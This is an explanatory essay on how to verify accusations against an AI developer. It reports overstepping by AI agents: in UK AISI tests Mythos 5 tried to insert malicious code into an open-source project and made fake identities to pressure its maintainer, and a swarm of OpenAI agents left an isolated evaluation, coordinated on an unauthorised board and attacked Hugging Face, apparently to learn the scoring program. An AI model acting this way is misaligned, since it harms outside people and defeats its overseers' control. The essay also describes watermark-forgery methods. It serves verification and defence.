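According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. Each model worked as an agent, using tools to carry out a long task on its own, and had to find protected data in a simulated network. The institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity.

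In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

In *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, Liu and Gold report no denial from Anthropic. The company stressed that the institute had tested its model under "deliberately permissive conditions", without safeguards or specific restrictions on internet use. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that under such conditions the attacks were "entirely unsurprising".

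UK AISI accepted part of this argument. It said its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and that faulty prompts in some runs had led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its intended scope. It also said that the configurations it tested were not commercially available, and that it could not yet say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

The conditions do not fully explain the unsanctioned actions, because some models took them more often than others. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. In some runs, Mythos 5 had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly and still went outside its scope.

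Anthropic's position also changed. By the end of August, it was attributing this incident and some of its own to poor operational security, and to its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It mentioned that some partners use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, so the model also runs that way outside testing. *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, in The Indian Express, reports that the company said in October that the underlying failures were "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents". Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Anthropic also maintained that the safeguards on its general-release models would have flagged the behaviour.

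The tests therefore support the claim that Mythos 5 sometimes attacks real people to complete a task when its filters are off and it has internet access, but they do not show that Anthropic's ordinary customers would encounter this. Like METR's measurement, this was not framing, because the institute published the test conditions with the result and worked with Anthropic to investigate it.

Reports can omit important details even when nobody intends to mislead. ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) mentions the missing safeguards and open internet access, but describes a test of two models. It omits the five that took no unsanctioned action, which are useful evidence that the conditions alone did not cause the behavior.

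Later experiments gave an accuser more figures to choose from. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios for the institute (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Anthropic replayed part of the original attack and separately simulated an earlier incident of its own. All the figures below are for Mythos 5.

| Test | What it counted | Share of runs |
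|---|---|---|
| Original tests, UK AISI | Any unsanctioned action on the live internet | 21% (9 of 43) |
| 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues | An attempt to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise | 60% |
| Simulation of an earlier incident, Anthropic | A severely harmful action | About 80% |
| Replays from one point in the original attack, reported by Kumari | Starting the attack on the open-source project | 83% |

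The replays began partway through a run that had ended in an attack, so they exclude runs that never reached that point. An accuser who wrote that Mythos 5 "attacks real projects 83% of the time" would be quoting a real figure, but it is about four times the rate in the original tests.

### Repeating the test

To check the report on D's model, the verifier can obtain the weights D committed to, rerun the test as the accuser described it, compare the range of results, and ask a second evaluator to do the same.

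D would have to give a neutral body a hash of each finished model before any accusation. This commitment would prevent a guilty D from substituting a harmless model and let an innocent D prove that it hasn't. Saving the same weights in a different file format also changes the hash, so a mismatch with the file that D supplies may have an innocent explanation. The system prompt and filter settings need their own commitments, because the hash of the weights does not cover them.

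If D made no commitment, the verifier can compare the supplied model with the one D's customers use. The verifier learns little from this if the accusation concerns a secret model.

Rerunning the test requires the accuser's prompts, tools, computing budget and scoring program. Even well-documented results can be hard to reproduce. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some of Anthropic's headline results depend on internal testing software, large budgets or configurations that outsiders cannot get through the public service. It adds that this is common in the industry.

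The verifier should first follow the stated protocol exactly and then change one condition at a time. Järviniemi and colleagues did something similar with Mythos 5. They edited the model's summary of its own work from just before it submitted the malicious code, then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. They made up to 16 edits that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Even with all 16, the model continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in only three of 25 samples.

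This result partly supports both sides. Better information about the target would probably not have prevented the attack, so the test's ambiguity was not the main cause. But an explicit prohibition usually did prevent it, which supports Anthropic's point that the missing restrictions mattered. For D, the equivalent experiment would be to ask the pathogen questions with the safeguards off and then on.

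A single transcript is weak evidence of how often a model does something. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped attacking a system after identifying it as real. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in that transcript, it continued the attack in most of the reruns. The original transcript had made the model look safer than it was, and a single transcript of bad behaviour could make D's model look more dangerous than it is.

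Suppose D's accuser reports dangerous answers in 12 of 20 runs, but the verifier gets them in only 5 of 100. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of at least 12 in 20 would be roughly one in 50 billion, so luck doesn't explain the difference. It could still have an honest cause, such as a setting the accuser forgot to mention. The verifier should look for one before concluding that somebody invented the results or used another model.

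Failing to reproduce a rare event is much weaker evidence. If D's model gives a dangerous answer in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that 100 reruns will produce none. Reruns without a dangerous answer can therefore refute a claim that the model usually behaves dangerously, but not a claim that it once did.

The model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Anthropic's newer models made fewer attacks than Mythos 5 but were more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. The researchers could not tell whether the models had improved or had only noticed the test. In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated. A verifier who reruns a dangerous test in a safe simulation may therefore get a different result from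 the one an honest accuser got by running it for real.

The second evaluator should use its own machines and write its own scoring program, since reusing the first evaluator's program would repeat its mistakes. UK AISI and Anthropic each analysed the July transcripts, and UK AISI is sharing them with METR for an independent review. Even preparing for outside review can help. While assembling transcripts of its own incidents for METR, Anthropic found a set that its earlier search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

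Such checks usually depend on the developer's cooperation. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that one developer did not give an outside tester early access. If D refuses to supply its weights, the verifier should ask why before treating the refusal as a sign of guilt, because an innocent company would also want to protect its most valuable asset.

### Results that come with a proof

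D could avoid handing over its weights if a protected computer ran the test, an approach called confidential computing. D would privately supply the weights and the evaluator would privately supply the questions. The computer would then sign the result together with hashes of the weights, questions and scoring program. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard tests on the openly available model Llama 3.1.

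Running an evaluation in a chip's protected mode need not slow it much. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%, with almost no effect on the largest models. However, the signed result is only as reliable as the hardware, and an attacker who has extracted a signing key could sign a result for a test that never took place.

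Cryptographic proofs avoid that dependence on hardware. A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody carried out a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed using such proofs to let a developer prove a model's test score while keeping its weights secret.

These proofs take far more computation to produce. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports taking up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, although the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. If each pass covered about 2,000 tokens, proving a test with UK AISI's budget of 100 million tokens would take about 50,000 passes, or seventeen months at that speed. Many machines could share the work, but the most advanced models have many more than 13 billion weights.

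Either method could show that a model with a particular hash produced particular answers, but not that D made the model. An accuser could fine-tune a model that D has released, run the test on a protected machine and get a valid signature on the dangerous answers, so the verifier would still have to compare the hash with D's commitments. A signature also would not settle how to score the answers, so it would not have made METR's 270-hour figure more robust.

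These proposals mainly address a developer who might exaggerate how safe its model is. An accuser has the opposite incentive and could run a thousand signed tests, then publish only the worst three. To prevent this, the evaluator could commit to the number of runs beforehand and have the protected program number each result, so anyone could see that 997 results were missing.

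## Checking whether an output, model or attack came from the accused

A signed test can show that a particular model gave a dangerous answer, but the accuser still has to connect that model with D. Suppose the file also contains a page of pathogen instructions that somebody posted on a public forum. D denies that its model wrote the page, but D's own detection software finds D's watermark in it. The watermark looks like much stronger evidence than a transcript, because a forger with only a text editor could hardly have added it.

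### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A watermark biases the pick. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) describes the most prominent type. A secret key and the last few tokens determine how the vocabulary is split into a green list and a red list, and the model favours green tokens. The lists usually change at every step, so a reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can reconstruct them and count the green tokens.

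Suppose that a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step. A 200-token text without a watermark should contain about 50 green tokens, and the detector measures how far the actual count exceeds what chance would produce:

> z = (green tokens − 0.25 × length) ÷ √(0.25 × 0.75 × length)

*Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) flags a text when z exceeds 4, the same threshold the scheme's inventors used. Here, that takes 75 green tokens. Ordinary text would reach that score about three times in 100,000, so if only D has the key, chance is a poor explanation for the watermark on the forum page.

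The watermark has the same flaw as a shared-key code, though. If D gives the key to a regulator, the regulator's staff can write watermarked text. If D keeps the key, everyone else has to trust D's report of the result, and a guilty D could claim that it found no watermark. Some researchers have designed watermarks that are harder to forge, but according to Gloaguen and colleagues, these give up other useful properties, which has kept them from being used in practice.

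### Copying the watermark without the key

A forger may not need the key to imitate a watermark. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, showed that a second model can learn a watermark from examples. They collected watermarked answers from Llama 2-Chat 7B, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. They discarded the refusals and trained another model, Alpaca-7B, to imitate the rest. They then asked both models a set of harmful questions and had GPT-4 judge the answers.

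The victim gave harmful answers to 0% of the questions, and the imitator gave harmful answers to 71%. Alpaca had answered 80% of them harmfully before this training, so the harmful behavior came from Alpaca, and the victim mainly contributed the watermark.

The detector reports a p-value, the probability that a text without the watermark would score at least as high. The imitator's harmful answers had a median p-value of 0.002 and a median length of 593 tokens. At that length, a p-value of 0.002 corresponds to a z-score of about 2.9, or roughly 179 green tokens where chance would produce 148. A detector that requires a z-score above 4 would not flag such an answer. But a verifier who accepted any p-value below 0.01 as proof would blame the victim for at least half of the harmful answers.

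Longer texts make the forgery more convincing. In 200-token slices of the same answers, the median p-value was a weaker 0.04. Because z grows with the square root of the length, two typical answers from the imitator would together score about 4.1, enough to pass the stricter test. The verifier should ask how many texts the accuser combined and how many it tried, because about two in every 1,000 innocent texts will have a p-value of 0.002 or less by chance.

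Gu and colleagues conclude that nobody should use a watermark to blame a specific model. They still consider watermarks suitable for detecting machine-written text, for example to catch cheating students, where the watermark's owner is not the one accused.

Jovanović and colleagues made forgery cheaper and more reliable. Their attacker sent questions to the watermarked model through its public interface and estimated from the answers which tokens the watermark favoured. The questions cost less than $50 at January 2024 prices. The attacker could then forge any number of texts, and on average over 80% of attempts succeeded. The attack worked without the key or access to the detector, and defeated a version of the watermark that earlier researchers had considered safe.

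The number of examples needed also fell in 2026. *RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used only 100, each a text paired with the watermarked model's paraphrase of it, to train small models to rewrite other texts so that they carried the watermark but kept their meaning. An accuser could therefore decide what the text should say and add the watermark afterwards.

They tested five attacking models against six watermarks, using 400 texts of 500 tokens for each combination. An attempt counted as a success if the detector flagged the rewritten text and the text kept its original meaning. Success rates ranged from 29% to 62%. The highest was against PF-Watermark, which is designed to leave the model's overall choice of words unchanged. An imitator trained on 10,000 examples, following Gu and colleagues, succeeded only 6% of the time against the same watermark.

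That 62% may be fragile, because success against PF-Watermark fell to about 25% with 200 examples instead of 100. The older method also did slightly better in three of the thirty combinations, all involving red-green watermarks. The new attack mainly reduces the preparation needed. D might notice somebody collecting hundreds of thousands of answers, but 100 paraphrases would look like ordinary use.

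Huang and colleagues also tested DITTO, an attack that An, Park and colleagues published in 2025. The attacker first trains an imitator, then studies its output and reproduces the preferences that the watermark left there. In a test of one watermark with a model of four billion weights, the detector flagged 94.3% of DITTO's rewrites, but only 56.0% were both flagged and close enough in meaning to the original text. The 56.0% figure is the relevant one if an accuser needs the text to contain a particular confession, but 94.3% is closer to the real risk if any embarrassing text will do.

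### Signs of a copied watermark

A successful forgery can still differ from genuine text. Gloaguen and colleagues reasoned that an imitator can learn which tokens are green after a particular sequence of words only if that sequence appeared in the victim's output it learned from. It can therefore choose green tokens reliably after common phrases but has to guess after rare ones. The real watermarking program has the key, so it can identify green tokens equally well after both.

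Suppose a genuine text and a forged one each have 1,000 tokens, half in common phrases and half in rare ones. In the genuine text, 40% of the tokens might be green in both halves. In the forgery, 55% might be green in the common phrases but only 25% in the rare ones, the rate that guessing would produce. Both texts contain 400 green tokens and get the same score from the detector, but in the forgery the share of green tokens depends on how common the phrase is. The researchers' test measures that link.

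Genuine text can also show a weak link of this kind. After "the United States of", for example, the next token is almost certain, so the watermark cannot affect it. To allow for this, the researchers give the first 25 tokens of the suspicious text to the watermarked model and have it write a continuation. They then compare the link in the suspicious text with the link in the continuation, which certainly came from the model.

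They tested the method on forgeries made by the techniques of Gu and colleagues and Jovanović and colleagues, with a threshold that should wrongly reject 1% of genuine texts. The share of forgeries it caught depended heavily on length:

| Length of text | Forgeries caught, depending on the attack and the watermark |
|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 16–62% |
| 1,000 tokens | 37–93% |
| 2,000 tokens | 73–100% |
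| 3,000 tokens | 91–100% |

Three thousand tokens are roughly 2,200 words, far more than the forum page in D's file. The verifier can combine several texts to reach that length, as the researchers did, but only if they all came from the same source. An accuser who mixed one forged page with twenty genuine answers from D's model would make the forgery harder to detect.

The accuser's best choice may therefore be a single text of about 500 tokens, long enough to carry a convincing watermark but too short for the forgery test to be reliable. All the texts in the experiments of Huang and colleagues were that long. They mainly report whether the detector accepted a rewrite and whether its meaning survived, not whether the forgery test would have caught it. An imitator that has seen only 100 examples ought to have large gaps in its knowledge, but this is a prediction, not a result. Gloaguen and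 colleagues expect that an attacker who learned the lists adaptively might avoid leaving these signs.

A forged page may pass the test, so a pass should not count as proof against D. A fail is good evidence of forgery if D's key has not leaked. That condition matters because the test can hardly distinguish D's text from text that someone else produces with the real key.

A forger can also take a genuine answer and change a few words, perhaps deleting "never" from a safety warning. Watermarks are designed to tolerate small edits, so the altered text will still carry the mark. The researchers checked that their test does not reject genuine text merely because a person has edited it, so it would probably accept this forgery. D would have a better chance of exposing it by finding the original answer in its records.

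The test requires D's key, and its stronger form also requires D's model. If D runs it alone, a guilty D could test many combinations of texts and publish only the one that looks forged. Instead, both sides could agree which texts to include, and a neutral laboratory could then run the test under an agreement to protect the key.

### Claiming ownership of an unrelated model

An accuser who has found a whole model may want to show where it came from. The owner of a model can mark it by training it to give particular wrong answers to a secret set of inputs. The owner can also fingerprint the model without changing it, by finding inputs to which it already responds distinctively. A stolen copy usually keeps these responses, even after some further training. If a suspicious model gives the same odd answers as D's, this seems to show that one came from the other.

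Researchers developed most of these methods to catch thieves and paid less attention to dishonest owners. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when the owner lies. In its setting, an accuser claims that a suspect's model is a stolen copy of the accuser's model, and a judge decides whether the claim is true.

Before any dispute, the accuser must make a timestamped commitment to its identity, its model, a set of test inputs and the expected answers. If a dispute arises, the judge checks that the commitment matches what the accuser now presents and is older than any commitment by the suspect. The judge then runs both models on the test inputs and calculates the percentage of expected answers each one gives. If both percentages exceed a threshold, the judge accepts the claim.

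A dishonest accuser can still frame a developer even though it must choose and timestamp its inputs before the suspect's model exists. Models that different people train for the same task often make the same mistakes. A picture of a cat, altered slightly so that one model takes it for a dog, may well fool other models too. The accuser can fill its claim with such pictures, have it timestamped, and wait for somebody else to release a model for that task.

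The judge's choice of threshold affects how easily thieves escape detection and how easily false accusers win. One option is to train several unrelated models and use the highest score among them. This threshold tends to be low, which makes theft easy to prove but also helps false claims succeed. Another option is to make several copies of a model, as a thief would, and use the lowest score among them. This threshold is usually higher, which protects innocent suspects, but a thief can modify a stolen model until its score falls below the threshold. A compromise is to average the scores of unrelated models and copies, which Liu and colleagues consider the most sensible option in practice. In each case, the judge has to fix the threshold before receiving any claim.

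They surveyed 16 ownership schemes and attacked six, using 100 pictures per claim. The results below are for a scheme by Adi and colleagues. The accuser had trained its own model, which differed from the suspect's in both design and training data.

| Unrelated model under attack | Threshold from unrelated models | Compromise threshold | Threshold from copies | Score in the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
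| Classifier of everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10 data) | 10.0 | 29.0 | 48.0 | 94.3 |
| Classifier of ten kinds of picture (ImageNet data) | 15.0 | 23.5 | 32.0 | 72.6 |
| Amazon's Rekognition service | 25.7 | 42.4 | 59.0 | 68.4 |

At the compromise threshold, false claims succeeded against every model under all six schemes. The threshold based on copies stopped every false claim against the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models under one scheme, because copies made under that scheme had scored a perfect 100. It also stopped the claim under a second scheme, DAWN, in one CIFAR-10 test, where the claim scored 69.3 and the threshold was 76.0.

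Rekognition is a commercial service that identifies features of faces. The researchers did not know its design or training data and could only send it pictures, yet their false claims against it passed every threshold for all six schemes. The score of 68.4 is less striking than the others because the task had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 50.

The accuser didn't need much skill or equipment. Preparing the pictures took less than 20 minutes on a single chip, plus a few hours to train the practice models that made them more effective. The accuser's model could also be worse than the suspect's. On CIFAR-10, an accuser whose model was 75.0% accurate could claim one that was 86.3% accurate. But the accuser needed data similar to the suspect's training data, and Liu and colleagues accept that models trained on rare or private data might be safe.

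The most useful defence resembles a control group. The judge trains several unrelated models and runs the accuser's inputs on them too. If the inputs also implicate those models, the judge rejects the claim. This works only if the accuser had to fix its inputs before seeing the suspect's model. Otherwise, it could choose inputs that fool only that model, and the control models would appear to confirm the claim. The researchers knew of no model with a timestamp in 2023, so anyone could have attempted the easier version of the fraud.

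A developer could also train its model to resist altered pictures. In one experiment, this reduced the false claim's score from 94.3 to 32.5, which would still pass the compromise threshold of 29.0 in the table. It also cut the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long.

### Asking for a specific code

In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in fingerprints that directly compare the outputs of two models. They chose pictures so easy that any competent model would classify them correctly with great confidence. Unrelated models then gave nearly identical outputs and looked like copies of one another.

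With one method, ModelDiff, the attack reduced the distance between the outputs of unrelated models on dog photographs from 0.131 to 0.093. Real copies had an average distance of 0.108, so the unrelated models appeared more similar than real copies did. The attack was less effective against another method, Zest, where it reduced the distance for unrelated models to 0.114, still above the average of 0.095 for real copies.

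Their remedy, FIT-Print, checks for a specific code instead of comparing how alike two models' responses are. The owner registers a code made of +1s and −1s, then adjusts the test inputs slightly until its model's responses produce that code. The verifier checks whether the suspect's responses produce it too. Unrelated models easily agree about an obvious picture of a dog, but there is no reason to expect them to produce the same arbitrary code.

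Shao and colleagues report that, in their tests, FIT-Print defeated every false claim, raised no false alarms about independent models and recognised every reused one. They were testing their own method, and a determined forger may try attacks that they did not. The principle is still sound, because a match on something arbitrary and specific is much harder to arrange, or to get by luck, than general similarity.

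### From theft to danger

These schemes are about theft, so even a perfect one would not show whether a model is dangerous. They apply most directly if a rival alleges that D stole a restricted model and is running it without safeguards. The rival would then be the accuser Liu and colleagues describe, and D's model might match the rival's inputs only because most models would. Their experiments used image classifiers, so the success rates may not carry over to language models.

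An accuser might also argue the reverse, that a dangerous model circulating online came from D. As before, the verifier should find out who chose the test questions, put them to several control models that certainly did not come from D, and set a threshold before seeing the results. If all the control models match D's as closely as the dangerous one does, the match is not evidence that the dangerous model came from D.

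A genuine match would show only that the two models are related. If someone else fine-tuned a model that D had released, the fingerprint would correctly identify D's work, but the accusation would still be false. If D never published the weights, the verifier has to consider whether someone stole them. D's timestamped commitments to its finished models may show whether the dangerous version was one of them.

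### Planted signs in the Olympic Destroyer malware

An accuser could also blame D for a cyberattack, perhaps by pointing to code or habits that resemble those of D's AI agents. Hackers have already used this tactic against one another. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disrupted the organisers' computer systems, including the Wi-Fi and the official website. Security companies named the malware Olympic Destroyer and soon found features that seemed to point to several groups, including hackers linked to North Korea, China and Russia.

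The best clue pointed to Lazarus, a group that the United States links to North Korea. Programs built with Microsoft's programming tools contain a block of data, called a Rich header, that records which versions of the tools built them. The security company Kaspersky found that the header in one component of Olympic Destroyer exactly matched the header in earlier Lazarus malware and matched no other file in Kaspersky's collection.

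Kaspersky's researchers at first took this as a sign that Lazarus was responsible. They looked again because the attackers' methods at a site in South Korea did not fit the group's usual behaviour. *The Devil's in the Rich Header* (2018) explains that the header matched programs built with Visual C++ 6, a tool from the late 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that tool came out, and its code came from a version of Visual C++ released in 2010. Somebody had copied the header from Lazarus malware into a program built with newer tools.

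Copying the header required no secret, so a match could not narrow the list of suspects the way a digital signature can. The match had looked convincing because the header was rare and the match was perfect. The forger changed one record of how the program was built but mistakenly left another that contradicted it. Anyone with a copy of the file could repeat Kaspersky's check without trusting Kaspersky, the Olympic organisers or any government.

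Exposing the forgery discredited the main evidence against Lazarus but did not identify the real attacker. In October 2020 the US Department of Justice charged six officers of Russia's military intelligence agency with offences including this attack, but the charges have not been tested at trial. Similarly, if somebody planted signs of D's agents in an attack, D might be able to show within weeks that the signs were false but still not know who planted them.

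### How investigators traced the Hugging Face intrusion

Blaming an AI developer for an attack is sometimes correct. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that somebody had broken into its systems. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had been taking a cybersecurity evaluation and were supposed to be isolated.

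OpenAI published its report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood, an AI safety research group, published theirs the same day. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

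This attribution is much stronger than one based on similar code, for two reasons. OpenAI identified itself as the source, although it had an obvious interest in finding another explanation. METR could also examine the agents' messages to one another and their reasoning, which would be far harder to fake than a file header. A forger would have had to invent tens of thousands of messages consistent with each other and with the attack.

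The evidence was harder for the public to check than the evidence about Olympic Destroyer. Hugging Face could see what happened on its own systems, but records of the agents' reasoning had to come from OpenAI, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI to supply complete records and on METR and Redwood to assess them. Because OpenAI was admitting the attack, it had little reason to invent incriminating records, though it might have had reasons to leave some out. If D denied an attack and supplied records that cleared it, the verifier would have to worry much more about omissions.

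The verifier can reduce that dependence by collecting the victim's logs and D's records before either side has seen the other's. If both contain the same unusual commands at the same times, a forger would have needed access to both companies. If the victim's logs contain activity attributed to D's agents that is missing from D's records, someone may have imitated the agents, or D may have deleted the evidence. A third source, such as a network provider's traffic data, could help the verifier decide which happened.

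Even matching records would not show who instructed the agents. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation, so no customer was involved. But if D's agents had attacked a hospital while working for a customer, or for somebody using a customer's stolen login, the records could correctly show that D's model carried out the attack even if D knew nothing about it. The verifier would then need the agents' instructions, as well as the payment and login records that help to trace a staged training run.

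## Checking leaked documents and insider reports

The file on D also contains a message from someone who claims to work there. Suppose the message came with a memo dated 27 February, in which D's head of research orders job 4417 and tells staff to leave it out of the company's reports. If the memo is genuine, it settles whether D's managers ordered the run, which is the hardest question to answer when a run may have been staged. But a memo is also one of the easiest items in the file to forge.

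### Examining the memo in order

The verifier should start with the evidence most likely to disappear. Forwarding a message can remove details, servers delete old logs, and a guilty D might destroy records once it learned of the memo.

The verifier therefore starts by recording how the memo arrived, who sent it and who handled it on the way. If the sender says she downloaded it from D's document server on 10 April, the server's log should show the download. If the memo reached a journalist in an unmarked envelope, the verifier has no such log to check. The verifier should also trace every copy to its origin, because one memo that arrives through both a newspaper and a friendly intelligence service can look like two independent sources.

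Next, the verifier gets the original file, hashes it and works only on a copy. A screenshot shows the memo's words but lacks the file's metadata. A missing original doesn't prove forgery, though. An honest employee may have photographed her screen because downloading the file could have got her fired. In that case, the verifier can look for the memo on D's own systems.

A word-processor file usually records an author's name, its creation and last-saved times, and the software and fonts used. Anyone can edit these details, so metadata that fit the story prove little. A contradiction is more informative, as it was when Kaspersky exposed the copied header in Olympic Destroyer. But some contradictions are innocent. Converting an old memo to a PDF gives it a new creation date, for example, so the verifier should ask what happened to the file before calling it a fake.

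If somebody e-mailed the memo, the sending server may have signed it using DKIM, a common system in which a digital signature covers the text and some of the headers. A valid signature from D's domain shows that D's server sent those words, unless somebody stole the key, but it doesn't show which person wrote or sent them. Messages that never left the company may have no signature. Companies also replace their keys, so the verifier may need an archived copy of the old public key.

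In 2022 The Washington Post had two security experts examine a copy of a hard drive said to come from the laptop of Hunter Biden, the US president's son. They verified thousands of e-mails by checking their signatures but could not authenticate most of the drive's contents, partly because people had handled the data carelessly.

The verifier then checks the memo for anachronisms, such as a job title that D introduced in May or an office it had already closed. People who worked at D in February will notice these faster than a forensic laboratory would.

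A document's agreement with known facts is evidence that it is real only if a forger could not have known those facts. A memo that gives D's address correctly proves nothing. If it gives the internal budget code for the run, and D's finance records contain the same code, an outsider probably did not forge it. A disgruntled accountant still might have forged it.

Finally, D should have a chance to respond before anyone publishes the memo or imposes a penalty. D might offer more than a bare denial, such as evidence the verifier can check that its head of research was in hospital on 27 February.

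### The Niger uranium letters

These checks can work quickly, as they did with the forged letters about Iraqi uranium purchases. In early 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was trying to establish whether Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, the central question in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. The United States gave the agency the letters in February.

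The agency compared the documents' form, contents and signatures with those of genuine correspondence from Niger's government, and reportedly needed only hours to see that they were fake. It also discussed the charges with the accused states, according to VOA. Unnamed sources told CNN (2003) that one letter had a "childlike" signature that was clearly not the president's. Another, dated October 2000, was on the stationery of a 1980s military government and carried the signature of a man who had not been foreign minister for 14 years.

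These checks required only some real letters and a list of ministers, not advanced forensics. A verifier with D's memo can do the same by asking for ten genuine memos from that month, preferably obtained from D's business partners so that D can't choose the examples.

There were reasons for doubt before anyone studied the signatures. Analysts at the US State Department thought the sale unlikely because a French consortium closely controlled Niger's uranium. The claim still appeared in the president's State of the Union speech in January 2003. The CIA's internal memo *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) accepted the International Atomic Energy Agency's finding four days after it became public, and noted that the United States had expressed concern about the letters when it handed them over.

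The story looked better supported than it was because it reached American officials by two routes. Italian intelligence had been sending them reports of the deal since October 2001. A year later, the editor of an Italian magazine gave the letters to the American embassy in Rome, but they added no new evidence.

The forgery left some questions about Iraq and Niger open. A British inquiry led by Lord Butler concluded in 2004 that the claim that Iraq had *sought* uranium was well-founded, because it rested on other intelligence and the British government did not have the letters when it made its assessment. The IAEA said that year that it had received nothing that would change its own conclusion. If D's memo also turns out to be fake, the verifier should discard it and everything derived from it, then see what evidence remains.

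### The Sledgehammer files

In January 2010 the Turkish newspaper *Taraf* published documents about Operation Sledgehammer, a supposed 2003 military plot to overthrow the government. An anonymous source had given its reporter a suitcase of papers, tapes and CDs. Some of the material was authentic, including recordings of an army seminar in March 2003, but the coup plan existed only as computer files. In September 2012 a court convicted more than 300 officers.

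Arsenal Consulting, an American forensics company the defence had hired, found that files supposedly last saved in 2003 contained references to Calibri, a font Microsoft introduced with Office 2007. Somebody must have written or changed them years after their stated date, on a computer whose clock was wrong.

The text had the same problem. The economist Dani Rodrik and his wife Pınar Doğan, whose father was the chief defendant, pointed out that the files mentioned a drug company, Yeni Recordati, by a name it adopted only after an Italian firm bought it in 2008. They had a personal interest in the case, but anyone could check the company's history.

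Some people who believed in the plot replied that the officers had updated their plans later. That could explain a recent name in a file on somebody's hard drive, but not one on a disc apparently burned in March 2003, since nobody can edit a file on a finished disc.

Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled in June 2014 that the defendants had not had a fair trial, partly because of how the courts had handled objections to the digital evidence. A court acquitted 236 of them at a retrial in March 2015, after the prosecutor said the digital files could not serve as evidence. Some had spent years in prison, although the font alone was reason enough to stop and investigate.

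The Turkish government blames followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen for the forgery, which he denied. People still disagree about whether the officers recorded on the genuine seminar tapes went further than a war game should. Those tapes made the forged files seem more credible. If D's accuser supplies nine genuine memos and one that orders job 4417, the verifier has to authenticate the tenth independently of the other nine.

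### The Bhima Koregaon letters

A document found on the accused's own computer may still need to be authenticated. In April 2018 Indian police seized a laptop from Rona Wilson, an activist in Delhi. It contained letters about an armed uprising, one of which discussed killing the prime minister, Narendra Modi. The authorities eventually accused sixteen activists, lawyers and scholars of terrorism offences in the Bhima Koregaon case, named after a village where violence had broken out that January.

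Arsenal Consulting examined a copy of Wilson's drive, again for the defence. It reported in February 2021 that an intruder had controlled the laptop for about 22 months and had put the ten most important documents in a hidden folder. It found traces of the intruder's software delivering the files. Some documents came from a newer version of Microsoft Word than the one on the laptop, and Arsenal found no sign that anyone had opened them on that machine. Arsenal later reported planted files on the computers of two other defendants, the lawyer Surendra Gadling and the priest Stan Swamy, who died in custody in 2021.

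Three outside experts who reviewed the first report for The Washington Post considered its conclusions sound. India's National Investigation Agency rejects them and says a government laboratory found no malware. The two sides report different findings, not just different interpretations, so a neutral laboratory with a complete copy of the drive could narrow the disagreement considerably.

Courts have been cautious about the letters for other reasons. When India's Supreme Court granted bail to two defendants in July 2023, it gave little weight to letters about them that police had found on other people's devices, because the letters were hearsay. The trial had not begun by January 2025, when the Bombay High Court released Wilson on bail, so Arsenal's findings had not yet been tested in cross-examination.

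Finding the memo on D's server shows where the file was, but not who wrote it. The inspector should copy the whole disk, including deleted material, and hash the copy in front of D's representative. This protects D from later additions and the inspector from being falsely accused of making them. The inspector should then find out which account saved the memo, whether the software that made it was ever on D's machines, and whether the people it addresses opened it or acted on it.

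### The letter about broken encryption

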